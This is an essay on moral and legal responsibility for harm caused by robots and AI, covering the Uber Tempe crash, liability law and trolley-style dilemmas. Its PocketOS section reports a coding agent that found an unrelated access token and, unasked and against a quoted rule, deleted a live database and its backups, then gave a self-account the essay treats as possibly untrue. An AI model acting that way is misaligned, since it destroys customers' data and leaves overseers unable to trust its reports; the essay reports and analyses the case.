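1. The injury is *attributable* to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, which means that it gives us a basis for judging them morally. They include those who put the robot to work in the home and those who designed and approved it. Porter treats this as an exception to the usual conditions of control and knowledge.
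2. These people are also *blameworthy* if they were negligent. Porter adds that careful people can be blameworthy too, if they considered only how likely and how severe the harm was and left out other moral values, or if their purpose didn't justify the risk.

The second step sets a low bar for blame and improves on asking only whether people were careful. If a company sends a fast robot down a crowded pavement just to film an advert, and the robot knocks someone over, thorough testing shouldn't excuse the company.

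The care home has a much better purpose, since the robots help residents and spare the staff exhausting work. If the manager and the designers weighed the risk honestly, Tom's injury is attributable to them but nobody is to blame for it. Porter's account therefore leaves a gap in blame, but it lets Tom ask them to answer for his injury, much as Kiener's does.

Some of Porter's other examples are less convincing as cases of blameless ignorance. A research assistant called the Scholar Bot shows a 17-year-old graphic accounts of Nazi medical experiments on children. Its developers had tried to keep out racist and sexist language, but they gave it access to all the main academic resources. They could surely have foreseen that a student writing about the Holocaust would come across something traumatic. In another example, an autonomous missile destroys a munitions factory and the debris contaminates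 a village's only source of clean water, but an ordinary missile could have done the same.

Porter's account may also be too hard on users. In one example, Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car when it detects a child in the road. The car asks her to take over but gives her too little time, and it hits the child. On Porter's account, the injury is presumably attributable to Jacinta as well as to the car's designers, since she chose to let the car drive. But the designers, not Jacinta, decided how the car would hand over control.

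Unlike Deborah Johnson, Porter doesn't think responsibility must always lie with people. She thinks present machines aren't moral agents, but a future machine might learn to behave in a genuinely altruistic way, and she would then give it a very small share of the responsibility.

### When ignorance is no excuse

A developer who didn't know about a danger may be to blame for not knowing, as John was when he didn't bother to read the sign above the treadmill button. If a test would have revealed the danger, and she could afford it and had good reason to run it, her ignorance doesn't excuse her.

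People usually dispute whether the developer had good reason for not foreseeing the harm. Nobody can test for everything, and a learning machine may change after the tests. But a developer who knows her machine will change has a reason to keep checking it after she sells it. If ignorance always excused her, she would also have a reason not to check.

Michael Zimmerman would object that she is to blame for skipping the test only if she knew at the time that doing so was wrong. Companies meet that condition more often than individuals do, because somebody usually has to decide how much testing to pay for. But in a large company, an engineer may know about the danger while a manager who doesn't cuts the testing budget. On Zimmerman's view, both might escape blame, which would give companies a reason to discourage staff from telling each other about dangers. This is a good reason to think his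 condition is too strict, at least for companies.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

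The car's task was to drive an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
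| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

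When the system finally predicted a collision, it held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. By then the car could no longer avoid her within the system's braking limits. Uber had designed the system to sound an alert and slow down gradually in that situation, not to brake hard to lessen the impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

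Uber could have foreseen this kind of harm, though not the particular accident. Nobody could have known that this woman would cross there at 9:58 that night, and probably nobody foresaw that exact series of misclassifications. Signs told pedestrians not to cross, and records for that stretch listed no pedestrian injuries in ten years. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators sometimes met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training covered such crossings. The NTSB concluded that such pedestrians "should be an anticipated safety risk" for anyone testing in a city.

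Uber could also have done more to prevent the crash. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked the videos that would have shown whether the remaining operator was watching the road.

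The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, but Uber seems to deserve much of it, given these findings. People's attention tends to drift when a machine nearly always works, and Uber should have expected this. That doesn't excuse the operator, who knew that her job was to watch the road.

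The crash is poor evidence that learning machines create responsibility gaps. Even if learned software misclassified the woman, people had decided that the system should discard an object's earlier positions and wait before braking. Uber changed both decisions after the crash.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The database held the live data that PocketOS's customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder described the incident in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and an engineer at Railway, which hosted the database, replied on Railway's blog (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your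 database. Guardrails fix that*).

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is separate from the live system, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway. This took nine seconds. The volume held both the live data and the backups.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. In its later explanation, which Crane published, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in Git, a program for managing code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Whoever wrote that rule had foreseen that an agent might destroy something, but the wording the agent quoted didn't mention databases.

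The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of what it expected, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not the explanation is true. If the agent's explanation is true, it deleted the volume as a means of fixing the login problem, and the loss of the live data was an unforeseen side effect.

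The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the newer data.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and he says he didn't know it could also delete data. He complains that Railway didn't let customers restrict their tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the process didn't make clear which one to choose. Both agree that this token gave far more access than the work required.

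Railway was in a better position to see the danger. It gave customers who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same command through its API, the interface for other software. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

This kind of harm wasn't new, either. In July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted data from a customer's production database. Replit's chief executive said this "should never be possible" and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. So by April 2026 anyone who sold coding agents, or connected them to live systems, could have known that the agents might delete the wrong data.

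Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane answered that he "didn't give it access, it found it". This is only a partial defence, since the token was in a file that the agent could read. He has a fairly good excuse for not knowing what the token could do, but a weaker one for not expecting the agent to use whatever it found.

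AI models also intruded into the systems of outside companies in 2026. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with agents have intensified the debate over who should be responsible.

### Four kinds of liability

Some laws apply only to people who intended harm or knew they were causing it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that such laws could give immunity to those who use AI programs, because the programs have no intentions in the human sense. But courts have long made people pay for harm that nobody intended, and there are at least four ways they could do so when an AI program causes the harm.

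*Negligence* makes people liable if they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. A court compares the defendant with a reasonable person, so Uber's failure to think of a risk is little defense if a careful company would have thought of it. Courts also generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Negligence fits the view that only people answer for what machines do, since the court examines people's conduct and treats the machine as something they handled well or badly. If everyone took reasonable care, the victim loses the case, as defenders of responsibility gaps predict.

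*Product liability* focuses on the product instead. Under the American rules that Ayres and Balkin cite, a product can be defective because of how the company made or designed it, or what it failed to tell buyers. To judge a design, courts weigh its risks against its usefulness. Uber's decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable would be an obvious design choice to challenge. Robots that learn make the rules harder to apply, because the defect must exist when the company sells or distributes the product. If a robot picks up a dangerous habit later, the manufacturer can say that the robot wasn't defective when it was sold. The victim's best answer is that a robot that can easily learn such a habit already has a defective design.

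Product liability is the closest of the four to Floridi and Sanders's view. They compare a machine's behaviour with a threshold, and a court can similarly find that a machine falls below a standard without looking for a guilty mind. Under product liability, though, a company has to pay when the court finds this.

European consumers have been able to claim compensation for defective products since 1985, and the European Union updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable, without proof of fault, for harm to people but not for lost money. Someone injured in a crash like the one in Tempe could therefore benefit from the directive. The clients in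 the bank robbery couldn't use it to get their money back, because they lost only money.

*Employer-style liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a junior programmer at PocketOS had guessed which volume to delete and deleted the wrong one, the company would still have been responsible to its customers. Ayres and Balkin think people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Employer-style liability for AI combines two of the views. The court first judges what the machine did, perhaps by comparing it with a competent human in the same job, and then holds a person or company liable for it.

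*Strict liability* goes further, because the victim doesn't have to show that anyone or anything fell below a standard. Under the traditional common law rule, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. Unless a special statute applies, dog owners are strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that their dog was unusually dangerous.

The rule for dogs depends on whether the owner knew about a kind of harm. An owner whose dog has bitten someone can't claim to be surprised when it bites someone else, even if he couldn't predict the victim. Cursor's makers had a warning of this sort. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of the Cursor team acknowledged a "critical bug" after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to stop. The Replit incident is a weaker warning because it involved another company's agent. But many companies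 build their agents on the same few models, so a failure in one product may reveal more about the others than one dog's bite reveals about its breed.

Strict liability is the legal counterpart of Floridi's faultless responsibility. It also suits those who think that sometimes nobody is to blame, because the victim is compensated without anyone having to find a culprit. It therefore closes Danaher's gap in compensation but not his gap in culpability.

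### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin would keep AI within these familiar rules. They compare AI programs to agents that act on behalf of people and create risks but have no intentions of their own. Their proposal has two parts:

- Where a law depends on intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.
- Where a law would require a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts should ask whether those who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law already demands more, as it does of people who manage other people's money, it should demand as much when they use AI.

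Ayres and Balkin's main argument starts from why states of mind matter in law. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making threats understood how frightening their statements were. Otherwise, fear of prosecution might stop people from saying things they have every right to say. A chatbot has no liberty to protect, and it won't censor itself for fear of prison. Ayres and Balkin conclude that the victims of AI programs shouldn't have to prove what a human wrongdoer was thinking.

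Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a politician's crimes, and it invents some. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If the chatbot knows nothing, the politician can't win. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, test for false accusations, filter them out where possible and warn users. A user who deliberately prompted the chatbot for defamatory material and then published it would count as having acted with malice.

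The proposal works well for Brown's system. A court could presume that the system intended to take the clients' money, since that is a foreseeable result of breaking into their accounts. The court could then ask whether the developers acted reasonably in letting this happen, without having to decide whether the system has a mind.

As an account of intention, though, the presumption has the same fault as Ashton's definition of direct intent, because it counts foreseeable side effects as intended. By that standard, the mine robot would intend the single miner's death even if his death did nothing to save the others. That may be acceptable for finding somebody who can pay, but it would be a bad way to decide whether the robot did the right thing.

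Both parts of the proposal also depend on what was reasonable or foreseeable, so they help only if someone could have foreseen the harm, even if nobody did. Tom would probably lose his case against the care home unless the law already imposed strict liability on someone.

Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that AI programs, "at least the ones we currently have", lack human-like intentions. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to experiments in which AI agents persist with goals and develop strategies. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This would preserve more of the difference between means and side effects than one general presumption would, but courts would have more work in each case.

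Gervais and Nay don't think this requires making AI systems legal persons, which is the closest the law could come to holding the machine itself accountable. Shruti Rajagopalan agrees and, according to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that companies, Hindu idols and even rivers can be legal persons because they have human officeholders who can be found, questioned and replaced under the law. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, and giving it legal status wouldn't create one.

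### Dividing the fault

Several companies often contribute to the same harm, so someone has to decide how much each should pay. The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires courts to decide how much of the fault lies with the developers of an automated system and how much with the businesses that use it. The rule applies only to discrimination claims about important decisions, such as whom to hire, and only if the system materially influenced the decision. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected on 20 November 2026 that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

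Suppose an employer uses a program for hiring, and it turns down older applicants. If the developer sold the program for hiring, both companies may be liable. But if the developer designed and sold it only for planning shifts, the developer isn't liable under this rule. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other, and the employer can't defend itself by saying it used an automated system.

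Colorado holds people responsible for what machines do, but its rule differs from Kiener's and Floridi's accounts, in which everyone who contributed can be responsible for the whole harm. Colorado's rule is fairer to a developer who made a small mistake, but worse for the victim if the party most at fault has no money.

The European Union has no comparable rule for AI, because it withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and said nobody calls such a charger innovative.

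Model developers may be the hardest to hold liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for developers of the underlying models. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic supplied the model, another company built the coding agent around it, Railway ran the database, and PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it. Anthropic could argue that it didn't choose the agent's permissions or know what was on the volume. But it could have foreseen that people would use its model to write and run code, and that some of them would leave a token where an agent could find it.

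## When every option harms someone

The engineers who programmed the repair robot in the coal mine can't plead ignorance, because they could foresee that it might have to kill one miner or let four die. To defend themselves, they would have to show that they gave the robot the right instructions.

In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) argue that the moral question is what people may program machines to do. They think it is misleading to ask what the robot itself ought to do, because present machines have no moral obligations. They mention Thomson's remark that a toaster ought to toast bread, which means only that a toaster that doesn't toast bread is defective. In that sense, a robotic weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised soldier tells it to, even at a civilian.

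Francis and Karhu argue that a simple answer, which they call the *Reduction to Acts Thesis*, is false. The thesis holds that people may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. If the thesis is true, anyone who knows what Thomson's bystander may do at the switch also knows how to program the mine robot.

### Choosing in advance

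In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) imagine a self-driving car with five passengers. A heavy truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads straight for them. The collision will kill all five unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. The passengers can't take over in time, so the car has to respond by itself.

Nyholm and Smids think it is misleading to compare this case to a trolley case, partly because of who decides and when. Thomson's bystander is alone and has to decide on the spot. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and citizens can discuss what the car should do years before it meets the truck, and the car only carries out their decision. They can also consider anything they think relevant, while the bystander knows little more than how many people are on each track.

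People who plan ahead usually have more than two options. The mining company could have the robot warn the single miner by headset, or keep trains off the line while anyone is working there. But planning doesn't always remove the dilemma. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) recalls a self-driving ambulance that the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined in 1996. Its programmers had to decide beforehand whether it would always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it hit pedestrians, or never do so.

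Planners also don't know who will be hurt, and Francis and Karhu think this can change what is permissible. In their example, three unconscious patients have the same disease. It will develop into one of three equally likely forms, each harmless to a different patient and fatal to the other two. A medical robot can then give all three a drug that would cure the two who would otherwise die and kill the one who would otherwise live.

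A doctor who already knows which patient is safe would, by giving the drug, kill a healthy person to save two others, and most people would object. But if the hospital has to program the robot before the disease develops, the drug reduces each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so all three have reason to want it. Francis and Karhu conclude that the hospital may program the robot to give the drug, even though a doctor who knows which patient is safe may not give it.

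A critic could reply that the hospital knows it would object to using the drug whichever patient turned out to be safe, so it should object now. Francis and Karhu admit that this principle is attractive, but they think common sense violates it. Most people would rather prevent one death than millions of headaches. Yet delivering millions of aspirins by road is bound to kill a few people, and hardly anyone wants to stop the deliveries. This conflict doesn't show whether the principle or common sense is wrong.

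The argument fits the mine quite well. Suppose five miners draw lots each morning, and the loser works on the side track while the other four ride the train. Before the draw, each miner's chance of dying if the brakes fail is 4/5 with a robot that does nothing, but only 1/5 with one that diverts the train, so all five would sensibly vote for the robot that diverts it.

But the same reasoning would justify a robot that pushes people off footbridges. If six people draw lots for their places, one on the bridge and five on the track, pushing reduces each person's risk of dying from 5/6 to 1/6. Anyone who still thinks the push is wrong must deny that improving everyone's odds is enough to justify an action. The reasoning also requires everyone to have equal odds, and in practice they often don't. If the newest miner always works on the side track, he has nothing to gain from a robot that diverts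 trains. Pedestrians who never ride in self-driving cars are in a similar position when owners decide how their cars should crash.

A program can also affect people before it runs. Francis and Karhu imagine police robots that respond to any hostage-taking by killing everyone involved, including the hostages. If potential kidnappers know this, they will probably never take hostages, so it may be permissible to program the robots this way even though it would be wrong to order such an attack. Deterrence works only if the kidnappers have heard about the policy and believe it. It doesn't help in the mine case, where the danger comes from brake failure rather than from someone's choice.

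### Doing nothing

Thomson's bystander can avoid killing anyone by leaving the switch alone, but a machine's designers have no equally simple option. If the mine robot leaves the switch alone, either somebody told it to or somebody knew the situation could arise and gave it no instructions. Nyholm and Smids think it would be unacceptable to leave a self-driving car unprepared in this way, because its designers would knowingly give up their responsibility to control what happens in traffic.

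The difference between killing and letting die may still matter. If the company tells its robot never to touch the switch, the failed brakes kill the four miners and the robot merely doesn't save them. But the company had months to decide what the robot should do, so it can't claim that it panicked or hesitated to interfere with equipment it didn't understand, as a passer-by could.

It also matters which trolley case a machine resembles. If a self-driving car is heading for five pedestrians and can only avoid them by steering towards one other person, it is like Foot's tram, and by her reasoning it should steer towards the one.

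The car that meets the truck is more like Thomson's bystander. If it stays in its lane, the truck kills the passengers, but if it swerves, the car itself kills the pedestrian. Foot's stricter duty not to injure people suggests that the car should stay in its lane and let five people die. Thomson's verdict about the bystander suggests that it should swerve. A programmer who told every car to minimise deaths would have taken a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing.

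### Risks instead of certainties

Trolley cases specify what will happen, but a real car can only estimate it. In Nyholm and Smids's example, the car has no data on how heavy the truck's load is or exactly how slippery the road is. The truck driver may steer back into her lane or brake half a second before the crash, and the pedestrian may jump out of the way.

Nyholm and Smids point out that many people who would refuse to kill the pedestrian for certain might accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him to save five passengers. They also ask about a 10 per cent chance. Presumably these people would change their minds at some probability, but we can't tell which from their reactions to the switch and footbridge cases.

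The philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves use low probabilities to argue that programmers can often ignore the usual constraints on killing. According to Francis and Karhu, the three reason that it may be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent chance of death on someone for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing a billion headaches. They conclude that, if so, people may program a machine to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, as long as there is only a 0.01 per cent chance that it will ever have the opportunity.

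This works only if the reason not to kill weakens faster than the reason to help as both become less likely to apply. Francis and Karhu find that surprising, and they add that even then, it would help only someone programming a single machine. If a company sells 100,000 cars and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of facing such a choice, the chance that none of them will is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045 per cent. So the company can be almost certain that its instructions will kill someone.

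### One choice or a hundred thousand

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom a machine acts for. She calls this the *moral proxy problem*. A self-driving car might act for its owner, who makes one choice at a time, or for its manufacturer or a regulator, whose decision determines what thousands of cars do.

In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody.

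In another case, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing him. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a car behind will crash into it, killing the two people in that car. The self-driving car's own passenger is safe either way.

| Policy | One case | Many independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the first accident | Saves 1 for certain | Over 100 cases, saves 100 for certain |
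| Go to the second accident | Saves 1.5 on average | Over 100 cases, saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100 |
| Stay in lane | Kills 0.003 on average | Over 100,000 cases, kills 300 on average |
| Change lanes | Kills 0.002 on average | Over 100,000 cases, kills 200 on average |

Thoma thinks a person who faces the rescue choice once may reasonably save one life for certain. She would say so even more confidently if the chance of saving three were only 34 per cent, although going to the second accident would still save slightly more people on average (1.02 rather than 1). But someone who decides a hundred cases at once, at the original odds, will almost certainly save more people by always going to the second accident, and it would be hard to justify doing anything else.

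How many cases it takes depends on how good the gamble is. With a 34 per cent chance of saving three, always gambling would still do worse almost half the time over a hundred accidents, and about 8 per cent of the time over 10,000. A manufacturer that sells a few dozen machines may therefore have little more reason to gamble than a single owner does.

Engineers usually try to build machines that get the best result on average. Thoma points out that this assumes the manufacturer's perspective, an assumption engineers seldom defend. Taking the owner's perspective might mean letting owners choose how cautious their cars should be. If they all chose to have their cars stay in lane, about a hundred more people would die over 100,000 cases. But if the manufacturer decides, an owner may have to live with the memory of a gamble she would have refused.

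This also makes it harder to share responsibility. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to hold designers responsible for the extra deaths if they were only following the owners' wishes, or to hold an owner responsible for a gamble that made sense only to the manufacturer.

In the lane-change case, the manufacturer's perspective seems better. The owner is safe either way, so her dislike of risk isn't fear for her own life, and it seems a poor reason to let a hundred more strangers die.

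### Who answers for the result

Nyholm says that philosophy students presented with the trolley problem often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the large man. Teachers usually tell them to ignore the law and concentrate on what would be right. Nyholm and Smids think ignoring the law is fine in a thought experiment but not for people who program cars, because those people have to decide in advance what manufacturers, owners and society can be responsible for.

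The philosopher Allen Wood goes further and doubts that trolley cases are useful to ethics. He points out that in real life a passer-by shouldn't be able to reach a railway switch, and would be criminally responsible if he killed someone by meddling with it. Like Floridi, Wood would often rather ask how anybody allowed the situation to arise. He approves of the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whom she would save with a single lifeboat and asked why there weren't more lifeboats.

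Allison's question is usually more important. But a shipping company that has bought more lifeboats may still need to tell its crew what to do if one sinks, and the mining company likewise has to decide what its robot will do if a train's brakes fail.

Responsibility may also affect who should bear the harm. Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen point out that the people in trolley cases are equally innocent, while in traffic one person's recklessness often causes the danger. If a motorcyclist speeds through a red light and a car can avoid him only by hitting someone on the pavement, it seems fairer for the motorcyclist to bear the risk.

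The bioethicist John Harris objects to letting machines "punish" people in this way. It would also be difficult in practice, because determining who was at fault is much harder than telling a vehicle from a bicycle, which Uber's car in Tempe failed to do in five seconds.

Another question is whether a car may favour its own passengers. Drivers aren't usually morally obliged to steer into a wall to save five strangers. According to Nyholm, a Mercedes representative said in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would always give priority to their owners. The philosopher Linda Eggert questions whether a driver's permission to protect herself extends to her car's software. Unlike the driver, a government that approves the software should value every citizen's life equally.

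Owners might be better off without this choice. As Thoma reports, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that if everyone can choose, each owner may pick a selfish setting, even though they would all prefer that everyone had an altruistic one. Making the altruistic setting compulsory would then be in everybody's interest.

### Do the rules against killing apply to machines?

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves have a second argument, which concerns what machines are and doesn't depend on probabilities. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review of the book in which it appeared, they argue that robots aren't really moral agents and that a robot ethics should therefore be consequentialist, which means that it should judge acts only by their results. Applied to the footbridge, the argument would be roughly this:

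1. The rule against killing one person to save five applies only to moral agents.
2. Robots aren't moral agents.
3. So the rule doesn't apply to a robot on the footbridge, and the best thing it could do is push the large man.

But Talbot, Jenkins and Purves don't conclude that people may build such a robot. People *are* moral agents, so the rules about killing still apply to them.

This last point greatly limits what the argument can show. A person may not roll a boulder onto somebody, even though no moral rule applies to the boulder either. We need to know whether building the robot is more like rolling the boulder or more like letting it fall.

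Eggert worries about a related possibility, which she calls the problem of *perverting permissibility*. Pushing the large man may be wrong partly because the person who pushes him uses him as a tool, which reflects badly on that person as well as being bad for the man. A robot that has no attitude towards him doesn't wrong him in that way. Perhaps the push is then permissible, and if so, it is hard to see why it should be wrong to put the robot on the bridge. A company could then make an act permissible simply by having a machine do it.

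Eggert doesn't accept this conclusion, and she suggests focusing on the victims instead. A rule such as "never kill civilians" depends on the civilians' rights, which are the same whether a soldier or a robot attacks them. Likewise, the large man has a right not to be pushed, whether by a person or a machine.

The attitude is also still present in the engineers. If they program a robot to push people off bridges when this will save more lives, they have planned to use somebody as a tool, even if they don't yet know whom. It makes little difference that a machine does the pushing. This reply is weaker if nobody programmed the robot to push people and it learned to do so as a way to save lives. But if its owners discover what it has learned and still leave it on the bridge, they adopt the plan themselves.

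Eggert also asks whether a machine can violate anyone's rights. On the usual view, you violate my right not to be killed by breaking your duty not to kill me. If machines have no duties, someone killed by a robot may seem to have suffered only bad luck, like someone struck by lightning.

Eggert considers two other ways to describe his death. Thomson once held that a right can be violated even when no moral agent is involved, but critics reply that a falling boulder can't violate anything. Alternatively, engineers could program the robot to behave *as if* it had duties. Eggert thinks such a robot would still lack the ability to recognise moral reasons and care about them.

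In the mine case, it may be enough to consider the company. If the company is permitted to program the robot to divert the train, it infringes the single miner's right for a good reason. On Eggert's account, people whose rights are infringed can have a claim to compensation even if the infringement was justified. The miner's family would therefore have a claim that the family of someone struck by lightning doesn't have.

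Eggert's emphasis on caring about moral reasons also puts her at odds with Danaher, who hopes machines can relieve people of tragic choices. She thinks some choices ought to be difficult, and that feeling distress at them is part of being a responsible agent. She takes this as a reason against leaving such choices to machines, though not necessarily a decisive one. If a robot would save many more lives than a conscientious human, it seems self-indulgent to insist on the human so that someone feels distress over the decision.

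### The Moral Machine

In the 2010s a team of psychologists and economists built the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should kill. The choice might be between two groups that differed in traits such as age, sex, fitness or social status. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, reports that the game had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time the researchers published their results in 2018. Around the world, people tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

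Nyholm adds that countries differed in how strongly people favoured the young and in whether they thought pedestrians who broke traffic laws should be more liable to die. The same team found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise harm but their own to protect them.

The researchers argued that such surveys matter because self-driving cars can't save lives if the public refuses to use them. Harris replied that society should make decisions about life and death through careful legal and moral deliberation, not by collecting quick reactions to cartoons. The researchers are right that engineers should know what the public will accept. But if most people wanted cars to spare the rich, we should argue with them rather than program the cars that way.

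Edmond Awad, one of the researchers, said the survey was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. But a month after publishing the results, he and two co-authors proposed using the data to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote.

### Dilemmas as tests for machines

LaCroix mainly objects to using such data as a *benchmark*, a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. A benchmark works well for recognising images, because there is a fact about whether a photograph shows a cat. For a moral dilemma, the "correct" answer is usually whatever most people in the survey chose. A program that scores 95 per cent usually agrees with that majority, but it isn't necessarily ethical. The survey also leaves out people who don't have easy access to the internet.

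LaCroix thinks researchers who use dilemmas this way misunderstand what thought experiments are for. Foot compared the tram driver with the judge to find out why we judge them differently, not to test whether her readers would choose correctly. A benchmark that scores each answer separately leaves out that comparison.

The same objection applies to tests that give a chatbot written dilemmas. A chatbot that says it wouldn't push the large man may only be repeating a common answer. Its answer is also weak evidence of what an agent built on the same model would do if it controlled a real switch.

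Johannes Himmelreich objects instead that self-driving cars may hardly ever face trolley cases. In a trolley case, the car can't avoid a crash but can still choose what it hits. At low speed, the car may have time to choose between a pedestrian and a wall, but hitting the wall probably won't kill the passenger. If the car is going fast enough for the crash to kill the passenger, it may have too little control to choose.

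Rebecca Davnall reaches a similar conclusion from the physics of braking. She argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) that a self-driving car should make the best emergency stop it can. As Nyholm explains her view, if the car is working normally and can't stop in time, braking hard is always safer than swerving. The Tempe crash fits this view well, since Uber's car faced no dilemma and should have braked.

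The mine robot case is harder to dismiss in this way because a train can't swerve and a switch offers exactly two tracks. So the objection shows that such cases are rare for cars, but doesn't rule them out for other machines.

Himmelreich would rather study ordinary situations, such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility. One driver's habits at crossings make little difference overall, but a car company's software determines how a whole fleet behaves at every crossing. Slowing down more would save lives but make journeys longer, so somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

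In such ordinary situations, the law can also create bad incentives that no trolley case would reveal. In the United States, the damages for killing someone depend partly on how much income the victim's dependants lose. A manufacturer that wanted to limit its costs would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

Himmelreich also thinks that trolley cases are suited to the wrong question. We use them to work out what each of us would do, but people will never agree about whom a car should hit, so a society needs a rule that its members can live with despite their disagreement. This is a good reason not to let one company's philosophers decide for everybody. But citizens negotiating a rule still need to know what they think of the alternatives, and trolley cases can help with that.

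Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases by comparing them, in Nyholm's account, with the ideal gas law in physics, which leaves out details of real gases but is still useful. He thinks that imagining such dilemmas helps us work out which values should guide self-driving cars in general, though he doesn't claim that the cars will often face them. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* also holds that a lack of realism doesn't make the cases useless, and that critics have to identify a difference that prevents our conclusions from carrying over to real driving.

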